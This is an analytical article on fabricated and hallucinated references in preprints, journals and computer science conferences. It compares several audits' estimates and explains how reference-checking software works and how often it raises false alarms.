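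In its simplest form, the calculation takes the unmatched share in a given month, *u*, and subtracts the share before ChatGPT, *u*₀. The difference is the excess over baseline, *ε*:

*ε* = *u* − *u*₀

Multiplying it by the number of references in that month, *R*, gives the estimated number of hallucinated references, *N*:

*N* = *R* × *ε*

The probability *p* that an unmatched reference from that month is hallucinated is the excess divided by the whole unmatched share:

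*p* = *ε* / (*ε* + *u*₀)

Suppose 0.10% of an archive's references were unmatched before ChatGPT, and 0.35% are unmatched in a month of 2025 when its new papers contain a million references in total. The excess is 0.25%, so the method counts 2,500 of the 3,500 unmatched references as hallucinated and the other 1,000 as real works that the search failed to find. Each unmatched reference has a 71% chance of being hallucinated, but the calculation can't show which ones are.

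Subtracting the raw shares would go wrong if authors had begun to cite different journals. An influx of papers that cite small Indonesian journals, say, would raise the unmatched share without any hallucination. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate the excess with a regression:

*U* = *α* + *ε*ₜ + *γ*ᵥ + *η*

Here *U* is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one, *α* is a constant, *ε*ₜ is the change in month *t* relative to November 2022, *γ*ᵥ is an allowance for the cited journal *v*, and *η* is the remaining error. The allowance is needed because works in some journals are always harder to find. On PubMed Central, where many unmatched references were to non-English publications, the team also dropped every journal that papers had cited fewer than ten times before 2023. That rule discards some real works, along with any hallucinated reference with an invented journal.

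The excess in 2025 was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% on PubMed Central and 1.91% (one reference in 52) on SSRN. SSRN has recently taken in many papers from outside the social sciences, but the increase remained when the team left those out. Across all four archives, the estimate for 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated references. This is less exact than it looks, because the data stopped before the end of the year and the team projected the final months from an exponential curve. Looser or stricter rules for matching titles changed the level somewhat, but the rise persisted.

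### Who cites hallucinated references, and whom they credit

The increase came mainly from papers in which a small fraction of the references are unmatched. This agrees with the *Lancet* audit. The *PNAS* audit found such references more concentrated in a small number of papers, although most of the affected papers had only one or two.

Hallucinated references are more common where authors use AI more. Zhao and colleagues ran the AI-text detector Pangram on a tenth of arXiv's abstracts and compared the scores with the excess of unmatched references in each subfield. The correlation was 0.44, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Another method of estimating AI use gave 0.36. Individual papers whose abstracts looked more AI-written also had more unmatched references.

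The researchers paired each paper that had an unmatched reference with a random paper from the same month and field that had none. Authors who cited hallucinated references had published much less before 2023 than their counterparts, but had almost caught up by 2025. Chatbots may have helped them write more papers and also led them to cite works that do not exist, though the figures cannot show that the same program did both. Papers by single authors and small teams had higher rates of hallucinated references than those by large teams, which have more people who might notice a strange reference.

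The names in hallucinated references were harder to trace to real researchers than those in ordinary references. The names the team could trace belonged to people who had published more and been cited more, and more of them had male first names. A program that picks probable surnames would be expected to produce this pattern. The gender result is rougher because it comes from a tool that guesses gender from first names. Real references in the same papers mostly had the same bias, which suggests that chatbots had proposed many of those too.

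### From preprint servers to journals and databases

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get through arXiv's moderation. The way moderators work helps to explain this. They usually start from the title and abstract, and look more closely if software flags the manuscript. An unusual bibliography can trigger a flag, but one invented reference among forty ordinary ones is unlikely to.

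Journals remove few fabricated references from the papers they accept. Of 261,928 bioRxiv preprints, 9,245 had at least one unmatched reference, and 3,992 of these had appeared elsewhere by December 2025. Among those the team could trace to PubMed Central, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the later version, after allowing for unmatched references that were probably real. In the medRxiv comparison, articles had fewer than half as many hallucinated references as preprints. This does not contradict the bioRxiv result, because the difference may also reflect manuscripts that journals rejected or authors never submitted.

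A journal's standing only partly predicts how often fabricated references appear in it. Zhao and colleagues sorted biomedical journals into ten groups by how often their papers become highly cited. The rate was markedly lower in the top group and markedly higher in the bottom group, but across the eight groups in between it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear trend. Topaz told Retraction Watch that his cases were concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers, but his audit covered only open-access papers, so it is not evidence that subscription journals do better.

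Fabricated references from published papers also enter Google Scholar. Some references exist only there, as entries taken from reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that their share has climbed steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Some of these entries will be real works that no one has put online, but few such works can have appeared suddenly in 2024, so fabricated references probably account for most of the growth. Fabricated entries also make future audits harder, because a fabricated reference that three papers have cited passes the third step of the search and counts as real.

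### Why the two counts disagree

For PubMed Central in 2025, both sets of results can be converted into fabricated references per paper. Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references in one paper in 458. Affected papers averaged 1.44 each over the whole audit, which gives about 0.003 per paper. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references were hallucinated. Papers in their sample average 51 references, so this would give 0.14 per paper. But the 0.27% applies only to references with a title. If 18.2% of PubMed Central references lack one, as in the four archives combined, the estimate falls to 0.11.

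| PubMed Central, 2025 | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References checked per paper | 39 | 42 to 51 |
| Share of these that do not exist | about 1 in 12,500 | about 1 in 370 |
| Fabricated references per paper | about 0.003 | 0.11 to 0.14 |

Zhao's team checked slightly more references per paper, but that explains little. Even per reference checked, their rate is about 34 times as high.

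The most likely reason is that most fabricated references have no PubMed ID. PubMed has no record of a work that does not exist, so any ID on a fabricated reference must belong to another article. A chatbot may have supplied the wrong ID, as chatbots often did for real works in Shin and colleagues' cardiology test, or software may have attached it. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article argued that few journals ask authors for PubMed IDs, so publishers or the archive must add most of them by automatic matching, which sometimes links an invented title to a similar real one. This explanation is unproven, but it fits the way journals produce papers. When the matching works properly, a fabricated reference gets no ID and is left out of the audit.

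Topaz and colleagues excluded 23% of references, about 11.5 per paper, which they describe as mainly websites, books and reports. If only about 1% of these were fabricated, the gap between the two estimates would disappear. Zhao's team excluded websites and reports, so the rate among the scholarly works in this group would have to be higher than 1%, but it would still be believable.

Other differences may also make Zhao's estimate higher than Topaz's. If a chatbot heavily reworded the title of a real work, Zhao's team may have found no match for it, whereas Topaz's team would have classed the entry as a reference error if they recognised the work. And if Topaz's program accepted entries that Google Scholar had taken from reference lists, it would have counted some fabricated references as real because the offending paper itself had cited them.

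Zhao's team may also have counted some real works as hallucinated because no database lists them. Their method allows for such works as long as they make up a constant share of references. If that share had risen from 0.10% to 0.15% in the worked example above, the method would still give an estimate of 2,500 hallucinated references when there were only 2,000. Someone who checked the unmatched references by hand would then find that 57% did not exist, instead of the expected 71%.

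The team checked the method by having eight students search the web, without using language models, for 100 unmatched references from each archive, all from the third quarter of 2025. In all four archives, the method's estimate lay within the margin of error of what the students found. With 100 references, that margin is about ten percentage points either way, so the method could be off by about a fifth. It could not be off by a factor of 34, because the students would then have found that nearly all the unmatched references were real. The students may have missed some obscure works, as *Nature*'s reporters could have done had they not set the unclear cases aside, but an error that large would require almost all the references they failed to find to be real.

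The 2025 results of the audit of science and engineering papers work out at about 0.003 fabricated references per paper. Zhao's estimate for arXiv, which covers several of the same fields, works out at between 0.13 and 0.16. The two samples contain different papers, and preprints may be worse than journal articles, but in the medRxiv comparison they were only about twice as bad. The gap is similar in size to the one for the audit that used PubMed IDs, although this audit used DOIs. This suggests that both audits' figures are too low because they looked only at references with identifiers.

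A third estimate, from *Nature*, depends on neither method. Naddaf, Quill and the company Grounded AI sampled about 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers from each of five large publishers. Software ranked them by risk, and the reporters checked the 100 most suspicious. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, 22 turned out to cite real works, and the rest remained unclear. At least 1.6% of the sample was therefore affected. The same rate across the year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications would mean more than 110,000 were affected. The *Lancet* audit's rate for the same year was 0.2%.

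The two samples differ, since *Nature*'s covered all subjects and included books. Reporters confirmed the 65 by hand but checked only the top 100, although the software had found some risk in a few hundred more. If 300 of those also cited a non-existent work, the share would be about 9%. Zhao's estimate for PubMed Central falls within this range. It would mean that 6% to 7% of papers were affected if each affected paper had an average of two hallucinated references, or 2% to 3% if the average were five.

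The *Lancet* audit is therefore best read as a minimum. It probably missed most of the affected papers, and it may have missed most of the fabricated references in the papers it found. If a paper had nine fabricated references and only one had a PubMed ID, the audit would count only one. This weakens the inference Topaz drew for Retraction Watch, that the fabricated references in many papers with only one or two are likely honest mistakes. A few in every hundred is a better estimate than one in 458 for the share of 2025 papers with fabricated references. Both teams used PubMed Central's files, so they could narrow the estimate by checking how many of Zhao's unmatched references have a PubMed ID.

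### What caused the increase

Neither study can show who or what invented a particular reference, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) points out. Topaz and colleagues name three possible sources: careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts or places on an author list. They found signs of paper mills. In 2025, one surgical journal published 11 papers with the same two core authors, on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. The papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. Changes in which journals the archive indexes may also have contributed, according to CIDRAP.

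The timing suggests that language models caused the rise, though less clearly than Topaz's team implies. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and the rise began about 18 months later. The delay between submission and publication, which the team gives as the reason, accounts for at most about seven months of that gap. On arXiv, where papers appear within days, the rise also began in mid-2024. Authors probably took most of those 18 months to start using chatbots for their references, or to start trusting them.

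Language models are much more likely to have caused most of the increase than paper mills working without them. Paper mills existed long before ChatGPT. To explain the whole increase, they would have had to expand at the same time in physics, law, biology and medicine, and mainly by producing papers with only a few bad references. Some paper mills may well use language models, so the two explanations overlap.

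People also invented or garbled references before chatbots, and some still do. Zhao's method subtracts these along with the real works that it cannot find, so its estimate excludes human fabrication at the old rate but would count any increase as hallucination. The method gives only a probability that a particular unmatched reference was hallucinated, and that probability is the same for all unmatched references from the same period. To learn where a reference came from, an editor has to ask the authors, as happened with the dentistry article, and rely on their answer.

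## Fabricated references at computer science conferences

Zhao and colleagues could estimate how many hallucinated references an archive contains, but could not identify them individually. Teams studying computer science conferences have instead examined suspicious entries one by one, and sometimes published them. Computer scientists present much of their best work at conferences, and the large ones put every accepted paper online, but the audits still produce different results. For NeurIPS 2025, one audit lists hallucinated references in about 1% of papers, while another finds at least two in about 5%.

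The audits differ in what they count. An entry that gives a real paper's title but invents its authors is strictly a reference error, because the work exists. Most of them still include such entries in their totals of fabricated references, because people seldom make this mistake and language models often do.

### Two lists from a company that sells a checker

The lists for ICLR and NeurIPS came from GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells an AI-text detector and the reference checker it used. In December 2025 it ran the checker on 300 of the roughly 20,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that the checker flagged 90 papers for references it could not find online, and that people then confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 50 of them. They did not count an entry if its title and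 authors clearly matched a real source, even if the other details were wrong.

The rate was one in six (50 of 300). If the 300 were a random sample, more than 3,000 submissions would be affected, but the company does not say how it chose the 300. It predicted only that it would find hundreds. Reviewers gave 45 of the 50 an average rating below 5 out of 10, though two averaged 8.

A month later the company checked papers that had already passed review. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and published 100 hallucinations that a human expert had confirmed. The definition was broader this time and explicitly included real works with added or missing authors, paraphrased titles, or first names guessed from initials. It excluded misspellings, dead links and other errors that a person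 could plausibly make.

The page's published table lists 100 entries from 51 different papers. The page's heading incorrectly gives 53 papers, while its text has "over 51". *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) repeats the figure of 53, and The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives 51. Of the 51 papers, 22 have one listed entry, 25 have two, and the other four have 4, 5, 6 and 13.

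The two missing papers matter less than the unpublished cases. The company says it found hundreds and published only 100, so the resulting 1% is a minimum.

GPTZero profits if conferences think they have a problem, and both pages advertise its checker. ICLR has since hired the company to check submissions. But GPTZero published the entries with a comment on each, so anyone can look them up.

### What gives an entry away

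Some entries contain errors that any reader should have noticed. One NeurIPS paper credits "WebVoyager", a real paper about a web-browsing program, to John Doe and Jane Smith, and gives an arXiv number, 2401.00001, that belongs to a different article. Another paper has two references by "Firstname Lastname", and a third cites preprints whose arXiv numbers end in XXXX. In these cases, a language model probably inserted placeholders for details it did not have, and none of the authors replaced them.

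Other entries look normal. One cites "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap" as a 2014 article in the *American Economic Review* by the economist Claudia Goldin. The subject and journal are plausible for her, but she has written nothing with that title, and the volume and page numbers belong to someone else's article.

Another reference, on the stability of power grids, names nine engineers who published a paper together in 2020, but its title, publisher, volume and pages are wrong.

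Ansari classified the 100 entries using the company's notes and judged that 66 had nothing in common with any real work, while 27 mixed real and false details. The most obvious fault in the other seven was different, such as a placeholder or an identifier belonging to another paper. One person did all the coding, and outsiders can't easily tell an invented reference from a distorted one. For example, the company found no match for a 2022 preprint called "Mineclip", cited in a paper on automated scientific discovery. The paper's authors then explained that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real 2021 preprint that shared only its first author and the word "mine" with the citation.

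### Conferences on language processing and computing education

Academic teams with no product to sell have found the same problem at other conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main language processing conferences, and their workshops. They checked only references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, searching four databases for each title. They counted a reference as a candidate fabrication if its title differed from every database title by more than about a tenth of its characters.

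This produced candidates in 2,950 papers. The team then searched for each work by hand, moving on to the next paper once it had confirmed one case. A reference counted as a case if the team could not find the work at all, or if it resembled a real paper but had at least two key details wrong, such as the authors and the venue. The team confirmed a case in 295 papers, one in ten of those suspected.

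Of those, 20 were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025 alone had 154, or 3.7% of its papers, and 105 of these were in its two main categories rather than in workshops or side tracks. The true number is probably higher, because if a language model copied a title correctly but invented the authors, the entry matched a database title and never became a candidate.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, looked for that kind of entry in computing education research. They selected 464 of the 113,588 references in 5,225 papers published between 2021 and April 2026. Each either had a real title with doubtful authors or cited a venue in the field but had a title they could not match. They counted an entry only if repeated searches found no valid record and it contained demonstrably false details, not just missing ones.

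Thirty entries in 14 papers met this standard. Thirteen cited works that do not exist, and the other 17 had real titles with at least some false authors. A stricter definition that counted only nonexistent works would exclude more than half of the total. All 30 appeared in papers from 2025 or 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a large conference in the field, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one.

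None of the confirmed cases came from 2021 to 2024, so ordinary human error is an unlikely cause. Under a looser definition, however, there are cases in those years. Xu and colleagues searched for the titles of 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight AI and security conferences, then checked the 2,530 that their software could not find. They confirmed that 739 were untraceable or seriously wrong. Between 2020 and 2024, such references appeared in an average of 0.89% of papers, with little change after ChatGPT came out. In 2025 the share jumped to 1.61%, so the earlier rate was already more than half the 2025 rate. For example, a 2022 security paper cites a talk called "Heimdallr" that is not in the proceedings named in the reference.

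Xu and colleagues suggest that the jump came from AI agents that write whole sections by themselves. The conference calendar is a simpler explanation. The rise on arXiv began in mid-2024, and EMNLP 2024 submissions were due by June of that year, so 2025 was the first full year in which the change could appear.

### Why NeurIPS comes out at both 1% and 5%

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, July 2026) reports the highest figure. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained two or more references that likely cited a nonexistent work or gave a substantially wrong author list. The study ignored wrong years, wrong venues and small variations in names. It covered accepted papers from those two conferences, ICLR and ICML, and usually fewer than 1% of references were affected. The researchers used their program,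 RefChecker, which looks up references in several databases and then searches the web for any it cannot resolve.

| Audit | Papers | What counts as a case | Confirmation | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esau and colleagues | 300 submitted to ICLR 2026 | Title and authors do not both match a real source | By hand | 50 (17%) |
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | Invented or altered title, authors or source | By hand | 51 listed (1%) |
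| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024–2025 | Work not found, or two key details wrong | By hand | 295 (1.7%) |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 at eight conferences, 2020–2025 | Title untraceable or seriously wrong | By hand | 604 (1.1%) |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers at four conferences | Work not found, or author list substantially wrong | Web search by the program | About 5% with two or more (NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025) |
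| Denny and colleagues | 5,225 on computing education, 2021–2026 | Demonstrably false details | By hand | 14 (0.3%) |

The gap between the two NeurIPS figures is wider when both use the same threshold. Only 29 papers on GPTZero's list, or 0.6% of those scanned, have two or more entries, so the newer figure is about eight times as high. The definitions cannot explain the gap, because GPTZero's definition is the broader of the two.

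GPTZero's list is incomplete, which is part of the explanation. One in twenty of the 5,290 accepted papers is about 265. With at least two cases each, they would contain at least 530, which is compatible with the "hundreds" the company says it found before choosing 100 to publish.

The other part is probably false alarms. Russinovich and colleagues describe their cases as likely, and human checkers tend to clear a large share of what software flags. Author lists are especially prone to false alarms. Denny and colleagues compared them automatically and examined 828 mismatches, of which 229 were faults in the publisher's own data and another 338 were acceptable variants or reports that people cite in many forms. Most of the real author errors were omissions. No more than 17 of the 828 were among the confirmed cases. RefChecker may handle such entries better. Requiring two cases in a paper removes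 many isolated mistakes, but it does not help when the same fault affects several references.

The results for USENIX Security also suggest that author lists matter. Xu and colleagues compared only titles and found 11 affected papers there in six years, or 0.57%. One in twenty papers in 2025 alone would be more than 11. Most of the additional cases must therefore have titles that can be found, unless the earlier search missed many cases.

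The most reasonable estimate seems to be that 2% to 4% of NeurIPS 2025 papers contain at least one fabricated reference. Hand-checked audits found 1.6% across eight conferences that year and 3.3% in the main track of EMNLP, and NeurIPS has tended to be above the average of the eight. If human checking confirms the count by Russinovich and colleagues, the true share is above 5%, because their 5% excludes papers with only one fabricated reference.

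### Whether a false reference invalidates a paper

For *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) asked the NeurIPS board about GPTZero's list. The board replied that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". It said authors might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it for a formatted reference.

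The board is logically right, since a proof does not fail because the introduction cites a paper that does not exist. Russinovich and colleagues found likely fabricated references even in award-winning papers. The "Mineclip" entry shows that the innocent explanation is sometimes true, or nearly so.

That explanation is much less convincing for the paper with 13 entries on the list, several of which have placeholders in their arXiv numbers. A model asked to format 13 real references would probably leave more of them recognisable. The reply also doesn't address claims that rest on a false reference. If a paper cites a non-existent study to show that a method works, that claim has lost its support, although the paper's own experiments may be sound.

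The reply also doesn't address what a false reference suggests about the authors' care elsewhere. The title of a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University mocked the reply, beginning *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). There is some evidence that false references are connected with carelessness elsewhere. Most of the affected ICLR submissions had low ratings, although these mean little without the ratings of the other 250. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that about half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably written by AI or with a lot of help from it, but his estimate relies on the company's own detector. Neither GPTZero nor Sakai and colleagues tested whether the affected papers' results were correct.

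A false reference is therefore a good reason to examine a paper more closely rather than dismiss its findings unread. The board's tone was milder than the conference's rules, which treat hallucinated references as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance, according to Shmatko and colleagues.

### What authors said when readers found out

Cho Kyung-hyun, a leading AI researcher at New York University, apologised publicly after a NeurIPS paper he had co-authored turned out to contain references fabricated by AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*.

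The researchers whose paper contained the "Mineclip" entry acknowledged a mistake in generating the reference and supplied the right one. Ansari found another of the listed references in the first version of a December 2024 preprint, whose authors later corrected it. That preprint and the NeurIPS paper with the same reference are both called "NFL-BA" and present the same technique, so they are almost certainly versions of one work. The false reference therefore more likely stayed in the authors' own files. Ansari instead concludes that a language model had learned it from the preprint and repeated it for other authors.

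An author can pick up a fabricated reference from Google Scholar without using a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues found an entry there for a non-existent ACL paper on tricking language models, "Distraction-based attack prompts", which at least two papers cite. They argue that a false reference alone should not lead to a penalty. Even so, an author who had tried to read the paper would have discovered that it did not exist.

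### Why three or more reviewers missed them

Each NeurIPS paper had at least three reviewers, and each ICLR submission on GPTZero's list had between three and five. In 2025 NeurIPS told its reviewers to flag hallucinations, but looking up every reference is not part of their job. When Xu and colleagues asked researchers who is mainly responsible for accurate references, 91.5% said authors and 3.2% said reviewers. Of the 30 reviewers who answered, 80% had never suspected a fake reference in a submission.

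Checking every reference would take more time than reviewers have. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025. In the February 2025 round of the system that handles submissions to ACL, the average reviewer had 3.9 papers. At about 40 references per paper, that is some 156 references, which would take one of Xu and colleagues' checkers roughly a month, although the references they checked were the difficult ones. Reviewers in the ACL system also have a reason to hurry, because their own submissions can be rejected if their reviews are late.

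Spot checks would often miss fabricated references, because most affected papers have only one or two. If three reviewers each looked up five random references from a list of 40, all three would miss a single fabricated one about two-thirds of the time.

A specialist might notice a strange title without looking it up, but many reviewers have to judge papers outside their speciality. At EMNLP 2025, false references were relatively common in new subject areas such as AI agents and the efficiency of language models. Sakai and colleagues suspect that these areas lack qualified reviewers. Authors in these areas may also use chatbots more.

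Review seems to stop some affected papers. In that February round, 30.3% of the submissions that authors had made public contained at least one candidate reference, compared with 17.7% of the papers accepted at ACL 2025. The comparison is rough because most candidates are false alarms and only 16% of submissions were public. Reviewers may also have rejected many of the affected papers for other faults.

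## How reference-checking software works and how often it is wrong

No reviewer has time to look up a whole reference list, but a program can do it in seconds. The better programs catch most fabricated references, but they also flag many real ones. Because fabricated references are rare, most flags on an ordinary batch of papers are false alarms.

### From a PDF to a verdict

*HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) divides the task into three steps, and most other checkers work in much the same way. The program extracts the reference list from the paper, splits each entry into title, authors and other fields, and looks for a matching work in one or more databases. Many checkers then pass unmatched entries to a web search or a language model.

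Extracting references from a PDF is error-prone because the file records where characters stand on a page, but not which of them belong to the same reference. The program has to find the start of the list and rejoin entries that run over a line or a page. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) covered 50 survey papers on language models and reported that 17% of their references could not be resolved. İlter then repeated the audit using the papers' LaTeX source files instead of the PDFs. None of the 939 references that the first version had labeled as phantoms was fabricated. The original program had often copied extra text along with a DOI, which made valid identifiers fail, and it had extracted no references from 16 of the papers. The second audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), all of which the first had missed.

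*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* (Spinellis) would avoid the problem by having each paper carry machine-readable records of its references, taken from the agencies that register DOIs. A submission system could compare these with the registry almost instantly. This would work well for references with a DOI, but most fabricated references probably have none, so they would be among the entries that someone still has to check by hand.

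Splitting an entry into fields is difficult because citation styles differ and authors leave details out. HalluCiteChecker uses a small trained model to label each piece of the entry as title, author, journal or one of 15 other fields. Other checkers use a large language model, which handles messy entries better but can make up details. Russinovich warns in the *RefChecker* documentation that GPT-4o may hallucinate DOIs at this step.

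The databases have gaps. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) notes that Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications, while OpenAlex covers more non-English work but with data of uneven quality. Many books, reports and web pages are in none of the databases. If an author cites a Chinese article by an English translation of its title, and the database has only the Chinese title, the titles will not match at all. A database may also return nothing because it has received too many requests. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that searches only Semantic Scholar and gives an entry a score of zero when this happens, as if the work did not exist.

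To compare titles, most of these programs count the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, *d*, and divide by the length of the longer title, *L*:

similarity = 1 − *d* / *L*

HalluCiteChecker and the program that Xu and colleagues used both set the threshold at about 0.9. The invented title from earlier, "Reaction times of nurses after three night shifts", has 49 characters. Replacing "three" with "two" takes four changes, so the similarity is 0.92 and the titles count as a match. Replacing it with "four" takes five changes, and the similarity of 0.898 is just too low. In Xu and colleagues' calibration, only 0.4% of real papers' titles scored 0.9 or less, compared with half of the titles that language models had supplied. But the threshold fails when an author shortens a title. One flagged entry, "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", referred to a real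 paper whose title spells out the abbreviations and adds a long subtitle.

A title comparison cannot detect a real title with invented authors, so many checkers also compare names. The one that Neralla and colleagues tested, on the AtomGPT website, scores title, authors and journal from 0 to 100 and combines them:

*S* = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

It labels an entry "verified" if it scores 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. Of the 100 entries on GPTZero's NeurIPS list, it labelled 66 likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. The average title score was 62 and the average author score was 8, so it flagged most of the entries because of their author names.

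Two of the six misses occurred because the program substitutes the title score for any field it cannot read. An entry with a real title, invented authors and no journal therefore scores 75, but if the program fails to read the authors, the same entry scores 100 and passes. The test could not measure false alarms because every entry in it was faulty, so a program that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

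Comparing author names also causes false alarms. In a sample report in RefChecker's documentation, the program marks an error because a paper cites Minh-Thang Luong and the database lists the same person as Thang Luong. Author checks miss some fabrications, too. Nine of İlter's 13 fabricated references combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and an automated author comparison flagged only two of the nine.

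Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) gave the remaining entries to a language model with a search engine, but used it only to confirm that references were real, never to label them fabricated. This rule is sensible because a person can verify a page that the model has found, whereas a failed search proves little. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, most of them from 2025, to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references. The average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model reached 56% by rejecting 94 of the 100 references. Newer models probably do better, but a model's unsupported judgment is still weak evidence.

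### RefChecker and four other tools

RefChecker accepts PDFs, LaTeX files, plain reference lists and arXiv numbers. It looks up each entry in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP (a computer science index) and the ACL Anthology (the archive of language processing conferences). An entry goes on to a closer check if any of these is true:

- None of the databases has the work.
- The entry has three or more authors and fewer than 60% of them match.
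- Its DOI or arXiv number belongs to a different paper.
- Its web link is broken or leads to something else.

A year that is off by one, or a different version of the venue's name, is not enough.

A language model must then search the web for a page devoted to the cited work. A mention in another paper's reference list does not count. If the model finds such a page, RefChecker compares the entry with the title, authors and year given there instead of accepting the model's verdict. This can correct cases where RefChecker first matched a reference to the wrong edition or to a similar title. RefChecker then rates a hallucination as likely, uncertain or unlikely.

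Russinovich and colleagues report that scanning one conference's papers cost about $0.04 each. At that price, checking all 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 would cost about $210. The time people spend on the flagged entries would cost far more.

CheckIfExist, a free website, searches Crossref first and adds Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex if the match is poor. An entry with a perfect title but entirely wrong authors gets 50 points out of 100, before further deductions. The tool's rule for flagging suspicious authors seems too strict. According to the published pseudocode, when the program consults all three databases, it flags every author who does not appear in all three records, so if one database lacks the work, it flags all of the work's authors.

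HalluCiteChecker runs on a laptop without an internet connection and uses no generative AI, so reviewers can use it without breaking confidentiality. It takes 7 to 35 seconds per paper, depending on the laptop, mostly for extraction. In its standard form it compares only titles, and only with local copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP, so it is poorly suited to medical papers. Sakai and colleagues confirmed that it finds the fabricated references from their earlier audit of EMNLP 2025, but this is a weak test because that audit used the same kind of title search.

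Hallucinator searches the most databases, including PubMed and Europe PMC for medicine, and also compares authors and identifiers. HalRef looks for agreement among four databases. It only accepts PDFs in the ACL conferences' format, but it can also read a separate reference file.

### A test on three documents

In 2026, Badalova and Mayr ran all five tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 problematic and 71 sound. Precision and recall in this table are calculated from their counts.

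| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% | 97% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 94% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% | 88% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% | 73% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% | 55% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the sound ones. Flagging all 104 references without checking them would give a precision of 32%, slightly better than HalRef's.

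Three documents are too few to rank the tools. One supplied 65 of the references, including 26 of the problematic ones. References in the same document share a layout and a subject, so a single extraction fault can affect many of them. RefChecker and CheckIfExist differ by one problematic reference and two sound ones, which could easily be chance.

The test also used a broad definition of a problem, which included wrong DOIs and outdated publication details, so the tools' recall for nonexistent works may differ. If Badalova and Mayr counted RefChecker's minor warnings as flags, its "likely hallucination" verdict would be more precise than the figure in the table. The more general finding that all five tools flag many sound references is more reliable, because larger tests support it.

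### Why most flags are wrong

Nearly a third of the references in that test were problematic. In published papers the share of fabricated references is usually below 1%, and this lowers precision drastically. If *b* is the share of references that are fabricated, *r* the recall and *f* the share of real references that the tool wrongly flags, then:

precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

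Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 references, 30 of which (0.3%) are fabricated, with a tool that catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. The tool would catch about 28 of the fabricated references but also flag about 100 real ones, so fewer than one in four flagged references would be fabricated. With RefChecker's rates from the test above, the tool would catch 29 fabricated references and flag about 5,000 real ones.

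Even a 1% false-alarm rate per reference would flag many papers whose references are all sound. If errors are independent, a paper with 40 sound references has a 33% chance of at least one flag. A journal that rejected every flagged paper would therefore reject about a third of such papers.

Real references are harder for software to recognise when they are taken from manuscripts and online sources than from official bibliographic records. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on both kinds. GPTZero's checker wrongly flagged 17% of the references from official records and 47% of those from manuscripts and online sources. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 0% and 48%. A tool that performs well on clean test data may therefore do much worse on manuscripts submitted to a journal.

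Shi and colleagues' own system did best on the real-world references. It caught 95% of the fabricated ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones. If 0.3% of references were fabricated, about one in 19 of those it flagged would be fabricated.

Xu and colleagues' audit shows the same effect with a much lower rate of false alarms. After they removed extraction errors, 2,530 flags remained, of which 1,301 were for valid references and 490 were for websites and other non-academic sources. The program wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand references, yet 71% of the remaining flags were wrong. Denny and colleagues confirmed an even smaller share of their candidates, 30 of 464.

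It is unclear how many invalid references Xu and colleagues' program missed. They checked 400 of the references it had accepted and found no invalid ones, but that result is compatible with up to about 0.75% of accepted references being invalid. Across 2.2 million references, that rate would mean more than 16,000 missed cases.

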